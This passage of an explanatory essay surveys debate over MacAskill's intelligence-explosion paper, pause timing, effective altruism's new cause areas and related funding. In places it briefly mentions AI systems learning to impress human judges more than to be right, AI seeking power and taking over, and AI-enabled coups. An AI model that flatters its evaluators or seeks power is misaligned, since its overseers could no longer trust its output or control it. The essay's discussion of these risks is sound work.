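For a single problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds only 12.5. For all four together, the first decade adds about 25 points and the second about 27. The combined curve gets steeper for the first ten years, then flattens.

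This holds only if all four solutions are needed. If each were worth a quarter of the future's value on its own, the total would follow the single-problem curve, and early years would again be worth more than later ones. Ord uses the same multiplication to defend a broad programme. Anyone who accepts it as a reason to work on several problems at once should also take it seriously as a reason to want more time.

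The example also shows a gap in MacAskill's reasoning. A limit on the total gain means that each doubling of the time must eventually add less, but not that this happens within the first year. Even for one problem, extending Wei Dai's pause from six months to a year adds less than two percentage points, while extending it from ten years to twenty adds 12.5. However, Wei Dai chose the ten-year scale, and the months MacAskill has in mind would include a great deal of AI labour.

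The disagreement is largely about whether AI labour would solve philosophical problems. Wei Dai thinks people can measure such progress only by their own judgement, and that an AI may learn to impress them more easily than it learns to be right. If so, MacAskill's proposal to use AI on these problems early could backfire. Wei Dai also expects large gains from long pauses because people might find ways to enhance human intelligence, and because humanity might at some point understand enough to make the right decision about AI, which would make the last bit of progress needed to reach that point very valuable.

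### Alternatives to direct research

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, develops a similar argument against research agendas in general. Michael Dickens expects no meaningful progress within ten years on philosophical problems that have seen little in 300. Most research addresses only one of the problems, and failing at any one of them could be catastrophic. Dickens therefore considers four alternatives:

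- **Research on strategy.** People could look for work that helps with all the problems together. The returns fall quickly, because at some point somebody has to choose a strategy and act on it.
- **A Pause.** AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they mostly ignore the other problems. On the other hand, most people care little about AI welfare or the suffering of wild animals, so an aligned superintelligence might handle these better than humans with more time would.
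- **Human-level AI first.** AI assistants could help with the problems before anyone builds superintelligence. This still requires a halt before the explosion, so the groundwork for one has to start now.
- **Steering superintelligence towards philosophy.** Experts can tell Kant from an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether Kant is better than Hume, so they would struggle to train a system that surpasses both. A system that found the right answers would also have to act on them. Most moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, and it continues.

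Dickens prefers a Pause but doubts that it is achievable or that it would help. In March 2026 calebp objected that human-level AI should be able to solve the problems humans can solve, and that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are. METR found that models in 2026 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which gives Dickens's doubts some support but concerns only today's models. The finding matters most for the period just before superintelligence, when AI may be able to speed up its own development but not yet give reliable advice on what to do with the result. Dickens had also denied that stopping at human-level AI would reduce the risk of misalignment. calebp thought it would, because human-level systems are easier to control and test than superintelligent ones.

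A reader who was researching inequality and the concentration of power gave a practical reason for working on other challenges. The reader wanted a global Pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, and could at least see useful things to do about power. That is a good reason for one person to keep doing research, but a weaker one for a movement, which can recruit and train people for the work it lacks.

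The third alternative is close to MacAskill's own "pause at human level". In April 2026 Dickens returned to MacAskill's memo and asked why making such a pause possible is not a top priority if MacAskill supports it. The pause would need an international agreement, defined red lines and a way of tracking chips. MacAskill's list of 16 cause areas does not name it, although AI safety could include it.

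### MacAskill's own position on slowing down

Readers had already misjudged that position in September 2025, when MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that building superhuman AI would predictably kill everyone and calls for a worldwide halt. MacAskill wrote that the halt was extremely unlikely to happen, might do harm by letting laggards catch up with the leaders, and distracted from more practical technical and political measures.

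Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, published a long reply. He took MacAskill to be opposing government monitoring of computing power and telling governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence, trusting that alignment was easy, the companies were careful and progress was gradual. Bensinger argued that nobody could be more than 90% confident in all of that together, and that no parent would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

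Several people who knew MacAskill's views said this was a misreading, and Bensinger added a note saying so. MacAskill then rejected most of it. He called the risk of takeover high but not extremely high, gave 1–40% as a range, and repeated his own estimate of 1–10%. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures, including ways to slow the intelligence explosion, each help a little. He supports giving society more options, including monitoring computing power. He does not trust people to use superintelligence well, and expects them to make a mess of the future even if alignment succeeds.

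MacAskill conceded that he had worded the sentence about governance badly, and that readers who didn't know his other work could reasonably have missed any sense of alarm. He also said that having the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. This removes most of the apparent disagreement over whether governments should act, but not the disagreement over how much they need to do. A LessWrong commenter asked how a collection of small measures could add up to decades of delay, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. MacAskill answers that nobody has shown that only a global moratorium would make a difference. That is persuasive if the risk is 5%, but if it is 90%, small reductions leave most of the danger in place.

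MacAskill also admitted a "grain of truth" in the accusation that he wants to go faster. He often changes his mind about speeding up AI today, but was leaning towards thinking it mildly good. He argued that an earlier start would stretch the explosion out, as the paper proposes, and that there would be fewer chips when it began, so software could not get as far ahead. Society would also take AI seriously sooner and invest more in alignment.

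This is consistent with wanting to slow the explosion later, because he wants to reduce its peak speed. Faster progress in algorithms fits this reasoning best, because it uses up improvements that automated researchers would otherwise make rapidly. Buying more chips fits less well. MacAskill argues that if spending on AI had reached its ceiling decades ago, progress would now be slower and steadier. But if spending is still rising when AI automates research, it would provide more chips for running automated researchers.

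An earlier start leaves less time to prepare, and the paper's third premise makes that a serious loss, because treaties and institutions take years that AI can't easily shorten. Colbourn had a different objection, calling the idea reckless because nobody knows at what point AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally brought a software explosion forward or made one more likely, and said that people should not focus on speeding up frontier AI in general. MacAskill's leaning therefore depends on the alarm coming early enough for governments to build the means of slowing down. If they don't build them, going faster now leaves them less time to do so.

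## The effect on effective altruism's priorities

The paper's fourth premise is that broad preparation should begin now, but it doesn't specify who should do it. Effective altruists already work on malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI safety. To justify moving some of them to this preparation, the movement needs reason to think that they would do more good there than in their current work and that they would be good at it. MacAskill argued for both claims in "Effective altruism in the age of AGI", a memo he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 October 2025.

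### The memo

MacAskill said he kept encountering two attitudes toward effective altruism. Many people deep in AI safety treated it as a legacy movement that had done its job and could fade away. Others wanted it to return to its original causes, such as global health and animal welfare. He proposed a "third way", in which the movement makes the transition to a post-AGI society a major focus, though far from the only one.

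He counted five existing cause areas: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work that supports the movement itself. His illustrative new list keeps these and adds eleven:

- AI character (how AI systems should behave), AI welfare, and the economic and political rights of AIs
- AI-driven persuasion, and AI tools for better reasoning and coordination
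- AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles
- space governance
- s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale
- macrostrategy, or research into which of these problems matter most

He also gave rough targets.

| Part of the movement | Share | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
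| Teaching material | 30% or more | Areas other than AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health |
| Online debate | 50% | Making the transition to a post-AGI society go well |
| People's main work | 15% at first, later 30% or more | Areas other than the "classic" ones |

To explain why these areas matter, MacAskill refers readers to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, especially its sixth section, and to the last essay of *Better Futures*. His arguments in the memo itself are mostly about who would do the work. AI safety has fellowships that train newcomers, and a technical researcher can start on around $1 million a year including equity. Most of the other areas offer newcomers almost no way to enter. They also suit people who care about scale, change their minds quickly and take strange ideas seriously, and he thinks effective altruists are unusually good at these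 things. He concludes that people moving into these areas would be among the movement's biggest wins, and generally worth more than additional work on technical safety or safety governance.

His main caveat is that the areas can't yet absorb many people, because they have few organisations to join. He expects a period in which many people discuss the problems, a few do research or build organisations, and most pursue other careers until the field is ready. He compares this to work on AI takeover around 2014. His claim is therefore most plausible for the first few capable people to enter each area, and doesn't show that 15% of the movement could move soon and do as much good per person.

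MacAskill thought the case was especially strong for student groups, many of which had switched from effective altruism to AI safety. A typical member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028, perhaps too late to help much. Many of the other areas stay relevant after alignment has been solved or has failed, and they matter more if AGI comes late. This reasoning works better for the rights of digital minds than for coups. The paper expects coups to become a danger first, so a student who arrives too late to help with alignment would probably also be too late to prevent them.

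### Would these people do more good elsewhere?

Many of the comments were favourable. Claire Zabel had advised recruiters in 2022 to talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism. MacAskill wrote that the movement had since gone too far in that direction, and Zabel agreed. Zabel also saw a "huge and very important role" for the movement's style of thinking in addressing the questions AGI raises, but denied that its leading thinkers had abandoned it. Most still held its values, Zabel said, and were busy working on problems such as AI risk. Ord agreed that the movement needed several distinct AI causes, and said it had already benefited from adding governance to technical safety.

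Nick Laing liked the new mission but objected that MacAskill was judging the movement by its ideas and neglecting what it achieves. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming. Laing warned against hurrying people out of fields where they had spent years building skills and influence.

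MacAskill replied that the aim is to do the most good, not just a lot of good. He thought the next two decades would more likely than not bring more change than the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if the movement's old priorities stayed right throughout. Some of his new areas might turn out to be "damp squibs", but he was confident that others would not. If the paper's forecast of rapid change is right, the movement should expect to revise its priorities, but that alone doesn't favour these eleven areas over others.

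Figures that MacAskill gave a few months later support part of Laing's case. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 6 February, he estimated that the money going to effective charities had grown by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion. The Centre for Effective Altruism's main measures of the community were growing by about 20% a year. New Giving What We Can pledges had fallen from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023, after the fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to 80,000 Hours' transcript, he described growth of 20–30% a year since. This growth is good evidence against the "legacy movement" view, but much of it came from charitable giving, which the movement was already doing.

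A commenter called cb most directly challenged MacAskill's claim about marginal value. cb accepted that digital minds, AI character and macrostrategy might be about as important as AI safety, but thought them much harder to work on. cb argued that such young fields have few mentors and little feedback, so newcomers could easily achieve nothing or push a field in a bad direction, and that the few people wise enough to avoid this could also do some of the best work in AI safety. cb added that effective altruists tend to overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it, and that "EA is in trouble" is a poor reason to choose a cause.

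MacAskill did not reply to cb, and the memo's third reason for the new direction strengthens this objection. The reason is that people with the movement's mindset are far more valuable in AI safety than other technical researchers are. If so, AI safety loses more when one of them leaves than when an average researcher does, and the benefits of the new work should be weighed against that larger loss. MacAskill could answer that the same people are even more unusual in the neglected areas, but he doesn't make that comparison. He and cb are closer in practice, since both think most people should treat the new areas as something to consider in a few years.

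Jakob Lohmar thought MacAskill had put the emphasis in the wrong place. He argued that if the movement may have ten or twenty plausible causes instead of five, working out which ones deserve people and money also becomes more valuable. A commenter in the thread called Sharmake gave an example of such a judgment, arguing that gradual disempowerment was not worth much time or money because it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time. Sharmake expected automated alignment research to end that state fairly quickly, with the AI either seeking power and taking over or coming to serve its owners almost perfectly.

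Yarrow Bouchard rejected the forecast behind the plan, giving AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years. Bouchard also expected AI agents to improve little over the next few years, a prediction that METR's measurements from 2026 already contradict. In the memo, MacAskill had acknowledged a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass people within ten years, and he described his own focus as a plan for the next five.

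### Is effective altruism the right home for this work?

Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment and some of the other topics, feared that many people with the same ethical outlook would enter these areas. Effective altruists tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and to think in terms of individuals. Raymond D argued that this approach works badly for some questions, such as how AI will change culture, how power might shift from individuals to larger structures, or what counts as a single AI. Raymond D would not press a button that doubled the number of people in all these areas if all the newcomers leaned consequentialist.

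Wei Dai, who doesn't call himself an effective altruist, was wary of making effective altruism the hub for work on the paper's problems. He worried that people might think they had to be especially altruistic to find the problems interesting. He also saw strong altruism as a sign of overconfidence about philosophy, though he exempted people like MacAskill who talk openly about their uncertainty. He thought such overconfidence was dangerous in a field that depends on real philosophical progress, even if it may do little harm in a malaria charity.

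MacAskill answered that effective altruism should not be *the* hub and that ideally many groups would work on these issues, but that almost nobody was doing so, which left a choice between some work and hardly any. He asked whether it had been bad that effective altruists and rationalists did nearly all the early work on alignment. This is a fair reply to Wei Dai, but it doesn't answer Raymond D. The first people in a field choose its questions and train their successors, so a narrow outlook at the start can last. MacAskill also understated how many people were already working on some of these problems. Another commenter, Benjamin M., pointed out that AI ethicists outside the movement had been studying AI's effects on democracy and other issues on the list. People joining that debate could learn from them, which would also partly address Raymond D's concern.

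Zach Groff agreed that these problems were neglected but worried that the movement would become too narrow. He would recognise four broad causes (poverty, animals, AI takeover and post-AGI governance) and would be concerned if AI took up more than 50–60% of the discussion. In his view, a variety of causes shows newcomers that people can share the movement's principles and still disagree about where they lead. Groff and MacAskill nearly agree if MacAskill's 50% target includes debate about alignment. If that debate is additional, AI's total share would exceed Groff's limit.

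Chris Leong suggested splitting the introductory course in two, because some newcomers would resent a heavy focus on AI and others would resent spending weeks on questions that advanced AI might soon make redundant.

In the February interview, Wiblin asked why anyone with an AGI project would tie it to a name that FTX had damaged, or to unrelated causes such as shrimp welfare. MacAskill said he had no attachment to the name, just as he believes women should have the vote but doesn't call himself a suffragette. He wanted people with the right mindset, especially to work on AI rights and AI character. He expected AI rights to become a mainstream concern within five years, and said that on AI character, companies had mostly reacted to problems as they arose. His reply answers the objection to the name, but many of the memo's proposals concern the movement's own courses, student groups and forum,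 which people put off by effective altruism are unlikely to join even if they have the right mindset.

### Money, courses and debate since the memo

Funding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Eli Rose, who funds field-building at Open Philanthropy, commented on the memo that the team would not necessarily fund every area on MacAskill's list but was open to funding more of them than it received applications for. This fits MacAskill's caveat that few organisations and projects existed.

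In *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, Forethought offered funding, advice and operational support to people who wanted to reduce the risk of coups, even if they had no concrete idea yet. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it sought $3.9 million to expand its own work on subjects including coups, digital rights and space governance, and to build the field. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) both recommended Forethought to donors.

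According to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), Longview also invited proposals, due in July 2026, on the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems. It had sought much the same work the year before, so the memo can't be the reason for the programme.

Coefficient Giving's decisions have been mixed. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the funder's $10–30 million call for work on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, particularly in poorer countries. This is close to MacAskill's remark that people working on the older causes should also plan for AI, but it adapts an existing cause instead of adding one. AI for better reasoning, which is on his list, lost support. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning closed in February 2026.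 The funder then announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to back fewer of the proposals than planned.

In the memo, MacAskill praised an AGI strategy course by the training organisation BlueDot, which had already added AI-enabled coups to its reading list, but he thought BlueDot could go much further. The "Better Futures Fellowship", which began on 31 August 2026, is closer to what he wanted. ENAIS (2026), in *Applications Open*, advertised it as a free nine-week course for people who already knew about effective altruism or AI safety. Fellows spend five weeks in discussion and four on a project of their own. The topics include concentrated power, AI character, and "intelligence explosion and the grand challenges", which are terms from the paper.

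On the day MacAskill posted the memo, Toby Tremlett, who organises the EA Forum's events, asked readers how the site could encourage more discussion of post-AGI governance. The Forum's main event on the subject came the following March, when users debated whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals, according to the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week*. The topic had come third in a user vote, according to Tremlett's *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026). In April, Tremlett hosted a discussion of *Better Futures* with Moorhouse. The main thread of the animal debate drew 85 comments, compared with 13 for Moorhouse's thread. The gap suggests that AGI attracts more interest on the Forum when it relates to a cause users already know, although a debate week also gets more promotion than a single thread.

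### What can be traced to the paper

The clearest claim that the paper influenced priorities concerns 80,000 Hours, whose rankings steer many people's careers. In June 2025, three months after the paper appeared, 80,000 Hours published *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. The update suggested that it might be even more important for people to consider working on AI-enabled power grabs than on AI takeover, because so few people worked on power grabs. It also warned that the problem might prove less pressing as more people looked into it. The revised list of emerging priorities focused more on AI.

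Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition* reports that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new ranking. This is plausible, though Forethought was raising money when it said so and MacAskill has ties to both organisations. The claim also covers Forethought's research as a whole, not "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" specifically. Forethought's separate paper on AI-enabled coups is the more likely source for power grabs. 80,000 Hours had already written about some of the other problems, including digital minds, gradual disempowerment and s-risks.

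The ranking came four months before the memo, in which MacAskill acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had already moved significantly in his direction. He also pointed readers to a recent post by Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours that made many similar points. By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours listed extreme power concentration as a core problem and included space governance and AI-enhanced decision-making among its emerging priorities.

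A problem can be listed before large numbers of people can usefully work on it. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* presents 80,000 Hours' article on the subject as an interim overview, because specialists still disagreed about basic matters. Some feared a company's chief executive most and others a head of state, and nobody knew how sudden power grabs compared in importance with gradual disempowerment. This supports cb's view that it is hard to start doing useful work in these areas, and MacAskill's view that they need research.

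The movement's wider turn towards AI began long before "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", so the paper could at most have changed which AI problems people took up. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours dates its warnings about catastrophic AI risks to 2016. The EA Forum held a debate week on AI welfare in July 2024, eight months before the paper came out, as Tremlett recalls in *Propose a debate topic* (2026). MacAskill attributed the recent shift from effective altruism towards AI safety to the collapse of FTX and the rapid progress of AI.

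"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" has more directly affected how newcomers first learn about the subject. 80,000 Hours opens its ten-episode podcast introduction to transformative AI with an interview in which MacAskill discusses a century of technological progress happening in a decade. He also discussed the intelligence explosion and concentrated power in *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), an interview with Sam Harris, whose podcast reaches people well outside the effective altruism movement.

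Forethought's supporters disagree with at least one critic about how much such influence matters. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, wrote on the institute's funding page that its work had drawn his attention to several new areas of research. Neel Nanda, who recommended a grant, thought the work on coups had been somewhat influential, but said he had read little of Forethought's research and was relying partly on people he respected. A commenter named Serhat objected that publications, podcast views and influence within one research community don't show that any real danger has shrunk, and asked what independently verifiable result would show it. MacAskill's targets have the same weakness, because the movement could fill 30% of its courses and 15% of its jobs with the new areas without knowing whether a coup had become any less likely.
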